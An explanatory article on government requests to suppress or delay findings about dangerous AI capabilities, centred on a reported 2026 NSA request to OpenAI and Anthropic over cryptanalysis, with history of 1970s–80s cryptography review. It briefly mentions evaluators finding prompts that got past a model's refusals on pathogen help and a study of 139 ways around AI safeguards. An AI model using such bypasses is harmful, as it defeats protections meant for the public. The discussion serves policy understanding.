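# Government requests to delay or suppress findings about dangerous AI capabilities

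## What can be withheld, and who can ask

AI systems now produce results that some officials, and some of the companies that build them, want to keep from the public temporarily or permanently. A weakness in a widely used encryption method is one example, and a workable route to a biological weapon would be another. Governments have made similar requests of cryptographers, nuclear physicists and biologists for decades, and much of the American law on the subject comes from those disputes. In the latest dispute, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, asked OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 to limit or stop their research into breaking encryption algorithms, according to IRIB News, an Iranian state outlet relaying reports from the New York Times and the Financial Times.

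An agency can ask a company to stop a line of research, delay the release of a model, or withhold a finding. If the research stops, there is nothing to publish. If the release is delayed, customers can't use the model yet, but the company can still describe what the model did. If the company agrees to withhold a finding, it can continue the research and sell the product, but it can't tell people what it found.

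### The layers of a finding

A capability finding is either a result showing what an AI system can do or something dangerous that an AI system has discovered. It usually contains several pieces of information, five of which are worth separating: the fact that a danger exists, the system it affects, its severity, the method, and the working artefact (the code, genetic sequence or mathematical proof that implements the method).

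In a hypothetical case, a developer (a company that builds frontier AI models) has an unreleased model read the source code of a free program that most web servers use to unpack compressed files. The model finds a flaw that lets anyone take control of such a server by sending it a specially built file, and then builds that file.

The developer could publish only that its model has found a serious flaw in common software. Server owners couldn't act on that, but legislators would learn what current models can do, and criminals with their own models would learn that searching for such flaws is worthwhile. If the developer also named the program, owners could switch it off, but attackers would know where to look. The developer could instead withhold the name but disclose that the flaw gives attackers full control of a machine without a password and affects tens of millions of servers. Knowing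 the severity would be enough for a government to set aside people and money for the repair.

The method is the explanation of which lines of code go wrong and why. A researcher could present it at a conference as a general type of mistake, without naming the program, so that other programmers could check their own code for it. The artefact is the file itself, which someone could use to break into a server without understanding how it works. The developer might send it only to the volunteers who maintain the program, as evidence that the flaw is real and as a way to test their repair.

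The layers are much the same when the danger lies in the model itself. Suppose an evaluator (a government body or outside organisation that tests developers' models) finds that a model gives real help to a novice trying to make a pathogen. The evaluator can announce that some current model does this, name the model, report how much further novices got with it than without it, describe the questions that got past its refusals, or publish the transcripts.

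The layers are harder to separate in practice than to list. Google's quantum computing group tried to separate them in March 2026, for a finding that came from human researchers rather than an AI but has the same structure. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated what a future quantum computer would need to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions and much web traffic. They named the affected curve and quantified the severity: an attack would take at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (the operations that dominate the running time), or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. On their assumptions, a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, still far larger than any that exists, could work out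 a private key in about nine minutes once it had done the preparatory half of the calculation. They left out the circuits, which are the instructions the machine would run.

The researchers published the figures because people who overestimate the resources an attack requires will put off replacing their cryptography. But figures without evidence look unscientific, and an unsupported estimate can itself damage a market that depends on confidence. So the group also published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. They wrote a program that takes a secret circuit and checks that it performs the main step of the attack correctly on nine thousand random inputs. They released a hash of the circuit, a digital fingerprint that commits them to that circuit, and generated the test inputs from the circuit's own data, which made it hard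 to choose inputs that favored it. Outsiders can verify that the circuit passed. By the group's own account, the proof still revealed two facts about their approach, neither of them surprising to a specialist.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm exploited flaws in Google's checking program to produce a "proof" of better figures with no quantum advance behind it. Google patched the program, and Google's scientific claims stood. Still, a reader who could see the circuits would not have had to trust the checking program. Other researchers reproduced and improved the secret circuits within two months, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Craig Gidney, one of the Google authors, wrote on his blog that the team had not expected the proofs to survive the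 year. He also described how secrecy spreads, writing that "to keep one secret, you have to keep another."

### Information hazards and the need to know

People on the cautious side of these disputes often use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard." *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

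Several of his categories correspond to the layers above. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, so it belongs to the method and the artefact. An idea hazard can come from a general idea without specifics, such as Bostrom's example of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. He adds that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. An attention hazard arises even when the information is already public, because an adversary has a vast number of ways to do harm and a warning narrows the options. So even the single sentence in the invented case carries some risk.

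Taken to its extreme, that reasoning would justify silence about nearly everything, but Bostrom does not take it that far. He writes that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary who notices it infers that the secret is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, the "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also holds that ignorance has its own dangers, often greater than those of knowledge, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. His paper catalogues possible harms without estimating how common or serious they are, so calling a finding an information hazard raises the question of whether to publish it but does not settle it.

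Other people have to act on the information. The server owners in the invented case need to know which program is affected, roughly how serious the problem is, and what they can do about it. Most do not need the method. Scientists do, because they cannot correct or build on a claim they cannot check. Voters and legislators need to know that the danger exists, how bad it is, and often which model produced it, to decide whether companies may sell such models and who should test them first.

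A warning can also do harm if it comes too early. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* says that telling the public about a problem without a specific remedy can give adversaries the advantage until a remedy exists. That is a reason to publish the remedy with the warning, and sometimes to delay the warning until the remedy is ready.

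When only the general conclusions of a finding are public, outsiders have to take them on trust. The NSA announced in 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, and it joined two other US government offices in judging that the threat was not yet immediate or widespread. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears mount*, an Associated Press story, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare. He said he had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal", but added: "No, we can't give you all the details yet." Organisations could respond by moving to newer encryption standards, but they could not judge for themselves how fast to move.

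A decision to withhold information is harder to trust when the party making it benefits from it. A developer can describe an embarrassing defect in its product as a security matter. It can also advertise a frightening ability, then cite safety as the reason for refusing to share the evidence.

### Who controls what

At first the developer controls the model, the logs and the result. Unless a law says otherwise, it also decides which outsiders may test the model. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported that the two companies agreed in August 2024 to give the institute, a US government evaluator, access to new models before and after release. An evaluator controls its own tests and report, subject to whatever it promised in return for access. A government evaluator also answers to superiors, and its finished report can go unpublished. The Decoder's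 *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes this happening to a US study of 139 ways around AI safeguards.

A security agency often has no control over a finding, but it does have classified knowledge and the authority to issue guidance that other organisations follow. The agency may know that a result is more dangerous than its discoverers think and be unable to tell them why. The discoverers cannot know whether the agency has such information or is only exercising ordinary caution.

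If the affected software has maintainers, they control the repair. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) gives an example from machine learning with no such maintainers. Attackers can fool any image classifier or similar system trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, and nobody owns that method. Elliptic curve cryptography presents the same problem.

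Journals and newspapers get involved later. A journal's editors can ask for cuts or reject a paper, but a rejected author can post it online the same day. A newspaper may get the finding from a leaker. Its editors have then usually promised the developer nothing, and once they publish the finding, no one else can withhold it. A court can act only after somebody sues. It can then order any of the others to keep silent and punish them if they don't.

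### From request to order

A developer risks little by refusing a polite request. If an official telephones and asks it to leave the method out of a paper, no law penalises it for saying no. It may lose some goodwill and a few briefings, and it will take the blame if somebody later misuses the finding.

Coordinated disclosure also depends largely on consent. The finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after a set period. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes practices ranging from telling nobody to releasing everything, including working attack code. The options in between are private notice to a product's customers and limited disclosure, in which the finder withholds the attack code and other technical details but tells users enough to protect themselves. A finder who publishes before the agreed date has usually broken a professional custom, and the software's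 makers may stop cooperating.

Refusing a request is riskier when the request is coercive, meaning voluntary in form but backed by a threat of official punishment. American courts treat such requests as a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech and a free press. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's that her department would be less interested in pursuing certain unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that officials may try to persuade but may not use the power of their office to punish or suppress speech. A plaintiff must allege conduct that a person could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action to punish or suppress speech.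 Because the case was at an early stage, the justices assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether they were.

A request can be coercive even if the official has no formal power to punish. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), an earlier case that the justices relied on, a state commission that blacklisted publications had no power to impose legal sanctions. The Court still found coercion after looking at the commission's authority, the wording of its notices and how the recipient reacted. An intelligence agency could therefore be found to have coerced a developer even if it had no licence to revoke. Coercion is harder to prove when nobody makes a threat. A developer that hopes to sell its models to the government may withhold a finding after a mild request, to protect its chances of winning a contract that no official mentioned.

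A contract can require someone to keep a finding secret. The simplest kind is a non-disclosure agreement. Another common kind requires prepublication review, in which an author shows a text to an authority or company that can object, ask for cuts or refuse consent. Someone who publishes anyway risks a lawsuit and may lose their job or, if they are an evaluator, access to the next model. People usually sign these terms before anyone knows what the finding will be.

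Secrecy laws and export controls can apply to people who have not signed any agreement, and a breach can bring a fine or a prison sentence. A court can also issue an injunction against a particular publication, and a publisher who defies it risks punishment for contempt. Such an injunction is a prior restraint, meaning a government order that forbids publication in advance. The Casebriefs summary of *Alexander v. United States* (1993) defines the term similarly and includes orders from administrative bodies as well as courts. American law is much more tolerant of punishment after publication, when the public already has the information. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes a strong presumption against prior restraints, but publishers can still be prosecuted or sued over what they print. An official who wants a finding withheld therefore has good reason to start by asking.

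## The NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic over cryptography

According to press accounts, the NSA began with a request to OpenAI and Anthropic. The accounts mention no order, contract or statute behind it. The request was among the last parts of the affair to become public, on 3 December 2026, after a week in which officials, companies and anonymous sources had each given different information. The table lists the main claims and their sources.

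| Claim | When it happened | When it became public | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told staff not to use its models on problems that could break ciphers | Mid-November | 30 November | Anonymous: an internal message that a reporter saw |
| The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research | Some weeks before 3 December | 3 December | Anonymous |
| Anthropic's models found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography | Before 30 November | 30 November | Company, with a published outside review |
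| AI companies told the government of discoveries affecting encryption in use | Before 2 December | 2 December | Official |
| Those discoveries are separate from Anthropic's papers | | Early December | Anonymous: a US official and others |
| The discoveries do not compromise RSA-2048 | | 3 December | Anonymous: two people |
| Eight technology companies support the official advice | 2 or 3 December | The same day | Company |

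### OpenAI's internal limit

Cryptographers were uneasy before anyone reported an NSA request. In October OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results that it credited to an internal model, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported concern among some of the best-known people in the field. Researchers at the security firm Calif also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of the web. Another firm, Wiz, found them separately. PHP's developers released fixes later that month, on 21 October, and some organisations took their sites offline as attempts to exploit the flaws surged, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*.

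In mid-November Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the company's researchers to stop using its AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems whose solutions might break cryptography. The Information reported this in *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, after its reporter saw an internal message. Chen reportedly thought a cryptographic break could be worse than the PHP flaws and could "melt the internet." OpenAI declined to comment, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*.

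The reporter, Stephanie Palazzolo, clarified that OpenAI was not halting its cryptography work entirely, so headlines that called this a ban overstated it. Staff were not to ask the models cryptographic questions or use them for their own open-ended research, and the work that continued was on a "need to know" basis, according to the Free Press Journal. These restrictions limited who could look for findings, but nobody has reported a rule about what OpenAI would do with findings it already had.

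The same account raises an obvious flaw in the limit, which is that OpenAI has released models that outsiders can download and run on their own computers. If an outsider finds a weakness first, OpenAI cannot control whether that person reports it privately or posts it.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

Anthropic published its own work in the same area, including in a branch of cryptography that Chen had reportedly put off limits to OpenAI's staff. Researchers heard about the result before publication, after a workshop on lattices at MIT in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of a coming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" and said it would not endanger deployed systems. Two days later Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a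 link to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), readers took the link as a sign of something big, and Weis then had to explain that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement.

The four papers appeared on Monday 30 November. Lattice cryptography relies on certain problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions being hard to solve. Two American standards from 2024 depend on it: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both are post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. One of the papers gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems "asymptotically faster" than earlier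 methods.

"Asymptotically" describes how the work grows as keys get longer, so an asymptotically better attack can still be useless at every key length people use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old attack on a key of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2⁵⁰⁰ times the square root of 2ⁿ. At n = 200, the old attack takes 2²⁰⁰ steps and the new one takes 2⁶⁰⁰. They take the same number of steps at n = 1,000. At n = 2,000, the new attack takes 2¹⁵⁰⁰ steps and the old one takes 2²⁰⁰⁰, but nobody could run either.

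In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its method is "dramatically slower" than existing attacks at real key sizes, and that it had tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat. The company still lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

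The review group, 21 researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, broadly agreed. It called the scale of the attack "galactic", since the number of quantum operations required is at least 302 digits long. Three reviewers who spoke anonymously to NPR also called the attack completely impractical, because the machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. The group expected improvements soon, but considered it an open question whether they could ever reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, combining schemes built on different mathematics, and having the US standards institute, NIST, approve a wider variety of schemes. The review came out the same day as the papers, though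 several members had seen drafts beforehand.

Anthropic had given drafts to the US government as well. It then published "the most impactful full papers and proofs" so that others could test the work. That phrase suggests Anthropic chose which work to publish, though it did not describe anything it had left out.

Outsiders therefore got every layer of this finding, including the method. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, defended this approach to NPR. He argued that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would make anyone trust it more. Ciphers gain trust by surviving serious attempts to break them. The same reasoning counts against a research pause, since a company that stops trying to break a cipher learns nothing about how strong it is. The argument is strongest when the attack fails or is impractical, as here, and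 weaker in the first weeks after an attack that works.

### Two official statements on one day

On Wednesday 2 December the NSA issued its own warning and signed a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The two texts describe the same disclosures but give different impressions of the danger.

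The NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems, the government's most sensitive classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had worked with the government to "responsibly disclose" discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. It said these discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The agency also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An intercepted message that must stay secret for twenty years is therefore at risk if someone finds a way to decrypt it ten years from now.

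In the calmer joint statement, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026), the three offices assessed, in consultation with the companies, that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography." According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the offices expected such capabilities to spread to cybercriminals and US adversaries, and promised to work more closely with banks, energy companies and other critical industries.

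The two statements can both be true. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few systems, or widespread but some years away. The NSA was also writing for people who guard long-lived secrets, and its "significant threat" referred to the AI discoveries and quantum computers together, with no separate estimate for the discoveries. Still, an ordinary bank or hospital could not tell which reading of the joint sentence applied to it.

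The officials disclosed that a danger existed and loosely indicated its severity. They withheld the method and any working artefact, and did not name the affected system, although the NSA's accompanying guidance gave readers some basis for guessing. It told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that none of those methods had been approved for national security systems, and that the agency did not call any of them broken or weakened. The list shows what the NSA already wanted removed, which may or may not include whatever the AI companies had attacked.

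The officials also did not name the companies. The NSA referred to "frontier SI companies" in the plural, using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) noted that the agency had not said whether the disclosures went beyond what was already public. An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a discovery other than those in Anthropic's papers, but would not say whose it was. Hindustan Times carried the Journal's story as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

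Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then issued a joint statement saying that they "strongly support" the government's guidance and would help others to follow it. They published it late on Wednesday, according to the Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), though other accounts date it to 3 December. They added nothing about the discoveries. By signing, the companies publicly accepted the advice, but this does not establish that all eight had seen the evidence. Several of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had reportedly received briefings and asked the government for more detail, according to Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026).

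### What the NSA reportedly asked for

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report published on Thursday 3 December. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the NSA had asked both companies to stop their cryptography research, and to leave any work that continued to a few designated researchers in close contact with the agency. The NSA had made the request some weeks earlier, before the rumours about Anthropic began. The Times also reported that the NSA had spent recent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards and was guarding the results closely.

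Sabah, a Turkish newspaper relaying the Financial Times and others, gives a looser version in which the NSA asked the companies to pause the research or else keep it to small teams. A pause would stop the companies' search for cryptographic weaknesses, while the second option would let it continue with the NSA close to the people who find them. The agency could use such knowledge both to protect the government's own communications and to break other people's. No account of the request explains what the agency would do with the small team's results, or who would decide when to tell the public.

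The same day, the Financial Times reported that, according to its sources, the NSA's warning was prompted by unpublished advances at OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggested that AI could threaten current encryption sooner than expected. Two people familiar with the disclosures said that the advances did not compromise RSA-2048, which uses 2,048-bit keys and protects much online banking and email. ANSA's *Ft, 'progressi OpenAI e Anthropic dietro l'allerta Nsa e big tech'* (2026) includes the same assurance. Sabah makes the weaker claim that RSA-2048 is under no urgent risk.

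Even the stronger version covers only one standard. It does not rule out an effect on elliptic curve cryptography, the subject of Google's estimate in March. Neither the official statements nor these anonymous ones identify which cryptography the discoveries did affect.

Faisal and Sabah both describe an NSA request to limit research, and neither reports that the agency asked anyone to withhold a paper. Anthropic's conduct is consistent with this. If the Times has the timing right, the company published its lattice papers after the request and after the government had received the drafts. The request may not have covered finished work, or officials may have seen no harm in publishing an attack that nobody could carry out.

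The private discoveries were still unpublished on 4 December. The NSA's phrase "responsibly disclose", which resembles the language of coordinated disclosure, and the word "yet" in the Cloudflare chief's remark both suggest that the silence was temporary. But no official or company announced a publication date, or said who had agreed to keep quiet and on what terms. Research was being stopped and findings withheld at the same time, so the two are easy to confuse, but the reported request was only to stop research.

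It is not known whether the companies complied, and neither they nor the NSA have confirmed or denied the request. OpenAI's internal limit looks like compliance, since a need-to-know group is much the same as a small, dedicated team, and the limit and the request came within the same few weeks. But the reported message used the PHP flaws as its comparison, and Faisal, who describes both events, does not connect them. Chen could have been acting on the NSA's request, his own worry, or both. There is even less evidence about Anthropic. The lattice papers show only that it had done such research by late November, perhaps before anyone asked it to stop.

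### Rumour, markets and migration

In the last days of November, people who feared a catastrophe had very little information, and many guessed wrong, with some thinking Anthropic had broken RSA. Experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had an advance copy of the research, posted on his own initiative that Bitcoin and Ethereum were safe. He later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to people like him, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

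One sentence on the Friday saying that no system in use was at risk could have addressed his complaint without revealing anything about the method. Aaronson had written such a sentence, but he did not speak for Anthropic.

The official warning then revived the rumours that the papers had calmed. Officials had withheld both the name of the system and a usable measure of severity, so readers guessed at them. Polymarket, a prediction market, posted that the NSA was responding to Anthropic's discoveries, but the unnamed official contradicted this. Tangermann (2026) headlined his article *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, although the agency had written only that the discoveries affected some systems.

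Bitcoin slipped on the rumour before the papers came out and fell below $52,000 during the week of the warnings, while Sabah reported a rise in cybersecurity shares. People may have been trading on fear of a broken cipher, but the only evidence in the accounts is the timing, and cryptocurrency prices swing widely for many reasons.

The effect on migration, the replacement of old encryption with new, is harder to isolate because the work had begun long before. In March Google had brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029. President Trump's Executive Order 14412, signed in June, gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, and until 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. On 1 October the NSA announced further measures under that order, listed in its *News & Highlights*. From 2027 every new commercial product for national security systems must support quantum-resistant methods.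 The December guidance pressed people to do sooner what these rules already required. It set out steps such as listing where cryptography is in use and replacing old certificates, and suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change.

Cloudflare responded quickest, announcing that it would convert all its products and internal systems by 2027. But Cloudflare had been briefed, so its decision doesn't show much about how organisations respond to a warning without details. The NSA was urging those organisations to adopt standards built on structured lattices two days after Anthropic had lowered its long-term confidence in such lattices. The guidance left those standards unchanged, and the outside reviewers backed the move to them because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. A careful reader could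 check that the advice still held, since the reviewers' reasoning and the papers were public, but nobody outside the briefings could check the private discoveries.

### A product delay, and why companies agree

In June 2026 the government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 so that some customers would get the model before others. That request delayed a product rather than a finding, and outsiders can tell whether a company has complied with such a request by whether they can use the model. By October they could, and Calif's researchers were using it to find the PHP flaws. The public cannot observe an experiment that a company chose not to run, so it cannot tell when a research pause begins or ends, whether the company is keeping to it, or what it prevented people from learning.

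A company might agree to the NSA's request more readily than to a delayed release, partly because outsiders wouldn't notice. Customers aren't waiting for a new attack on a cipher, and refusing would expose the company to blame if something went wrong.

The company may also share the worry. Chen's reported message suggests that Chen needed little persuading. Or a developer may defer to the NSA's classified knowledge, which by then reportedly included the results of the agency's own AI-driven tests. The agency relied on the same advantage when it asked academic cryptographers for restraint after 1977, and newspaper editors are in a similar position when officials ask them to hold a story.

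Fear of punishment is the least comfortable explanation. In June the administration had imposed export restrictions on Anthropic during a long dispute, and the NSA reportedly lost access to the company's Mythos 5 model as a result, according to New Zealand Star's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, a repost from the Russian state outlet RT of a New York Times report. Anthropic therefore had recent experience of what the government could do to it, whether or not anyone brought it up. None of the accounts of the cryptography request mentions a threat, and without one a court applying the *Vullo* test would probably treat the request as lawful persuasion. The NSA also depended on Anthropic, since it had been using Mythos 5 to look for software weaknesses when it lost access.

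A request that relies on goodwill or fear can influence only the companies that receive it. The reports name two, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the three offices expected criminals and foreign adversaries to acquire the same capabilities. A pause at the two companies might allow time to replace vulnerable encryption, but how much time depends on how far behind everyone else is. Neither the NSA nor its partners published an estimate.

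## The review of cryptography papers from 1977 to 1987

The NSA first had to deal with outside cryptographers, most of them university researchers, in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the ideas behind public-key cryptography, which lets a person publish the key for encrypting messages and keep the key for reading them private. The NSA accepted that they had worked without access to secret material, but it still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal agency history cited by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's magazine.

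### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to warn the institute that publishing cryptography papers could break arms-export rules and expose it and its authors to prosecution. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference with more of them. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

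Hellman had asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. He then asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution under the arms-export law. Schwartz said the university would defend Hellman but could not pay any fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting the graduate students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own papers, because a long court case would hurt a student more than a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October they stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks, and the government took no action.

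In May 1978, the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas from private scientists. It added that a prepublication review requirement might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. A congressional subcommittee made the opinion public in 1980, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

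### Secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai

The NSA could also ask the Patent Office for a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor from disclosing an invention. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received one for a cipher device. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal, and the penalty for disclosure was up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

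Davida told the subcommittee that he first heard of the order by telephone. His department might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it. He had to name the people he had sent it to, which would involve colleagues, and he worried about having to prove that he had not leaked it himself. The university protested, newspapers covered the story, and the Patent Office rescinded the order in June. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in the open literature.

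Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors received a secrecy order at about the same time, for an inexpensive device that scrambled telephone and radio conversations. The NSA's reviewers had disagreed about the device, and Inman had requested the order himself because he believed doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security. Nicolai publicly accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the order in October. Both his order and Davida's were lifted after publicity, but Inman admitted a mistake only in Davida's case.

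Inman then required a board of senior staff to approve any further request. He told *Science* that if Davida had gone to an academic journal instead of the Patent Office, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." The NSA could therefore stop an inventor who wanted a patent but had no comparable power over a mathematician who only wanted to publish.

### Inman's appeal

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director and asked for a "dialogue" with academics. In a speech the following January he acknowledged that some people thought the government had too much power over private cryptology. "In candor, my concern is that the government has too little," he said, as quoted in *Regulating Contested Reality* (Technology's Stories). He feared that published research would prompt foreign governments to improve their ciphers, and that academics would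 independently discover methods already used in American equipment. He proposed restricting only a central core of information, with the burden of proof on the government, review by a court, and compensation for anyone who lost money.

An internal panel had given NSA director Bobby Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask for voluntary cooperation. According to the NSA's own history, he tried for a law first, but his bill was "dead on arrival." Cryptography research was also spreading quickly. After *Scientific American* described the RSA cipher in August 1977, its inventors at MIT received 7,000 requests for their technical report.

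That left voluntary cooperation. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel and Davida. They had no security clearances, so the NSA could not show them why publication was dangerous. They agreed to accept without evidence that it was, for the time being, and in May voted 7–1 to consider what their minutes called "a system of prior restraint," without committing to adopt one.

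Inman had meanwhile warned academics that the NSA might return to Congress for a new law if they could not agree. This gave them a reason to cooperate, though it was not a threat to punish anyone.

### How the voluntary review worked

The group considered and rejected compulsory review, partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily if review was voluntary. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the arrangement the group recommended in 1981.

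The NSA would first consult the technical societies about which areas of research to cover, then invite authors in those areas to send manuscripts. An author who agreed would send the paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would return it "promptly" with any proposed changes, cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An earlier draft had included strict time limits, but Wallerstein's summary of the final version gives no specific number of days.

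An author who disagreed with the NSA could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the agency's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could decline to take part, and those that did take part could still publish if the committee sided with the agency. The draft had been less favorable to authors, since its committee would have advised the NSA's director on whether the government should try to restrain publication.

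Davida was the only member to vote against the recommendation. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in a working system. He had told the House subcommittee that a microprocessor could turn a theoretical procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. He feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. He also thought weak commercial encryption was the greater danger to national security.

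By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security implications in two, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* put the total at more than 500 in January 1988. By then the agency would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number" of papers. At least one researcher had withheld work at its request. These counts cannot include papers that researchers never submitted or research they decided not to attempt. Landau reported that some computer scientists found that even voluntary submission had a chilling effect on research.

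The NSA was not entirely satisfied either. It worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough, might get through the review and do serious damage. A journal was reviewing each paper at the same time, so outside referees could also see sensitive material before the NSA had finished reading it.

### Research on federal grants

The NSA had more influence over researchers who depended on federal money. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, that it would not fund parts of his project because the NSA wanted to fund them. Adleman refused the NSA's money, partly because he feared the agency would classify his work. The foundation then gave him a grant, on condition that he report any results that might need classification and withhold them for up to sixty days while officials decided.

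MIT objected to the same wording in a grant for his colleague Ronald Rivest. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. The foundation agreed to different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

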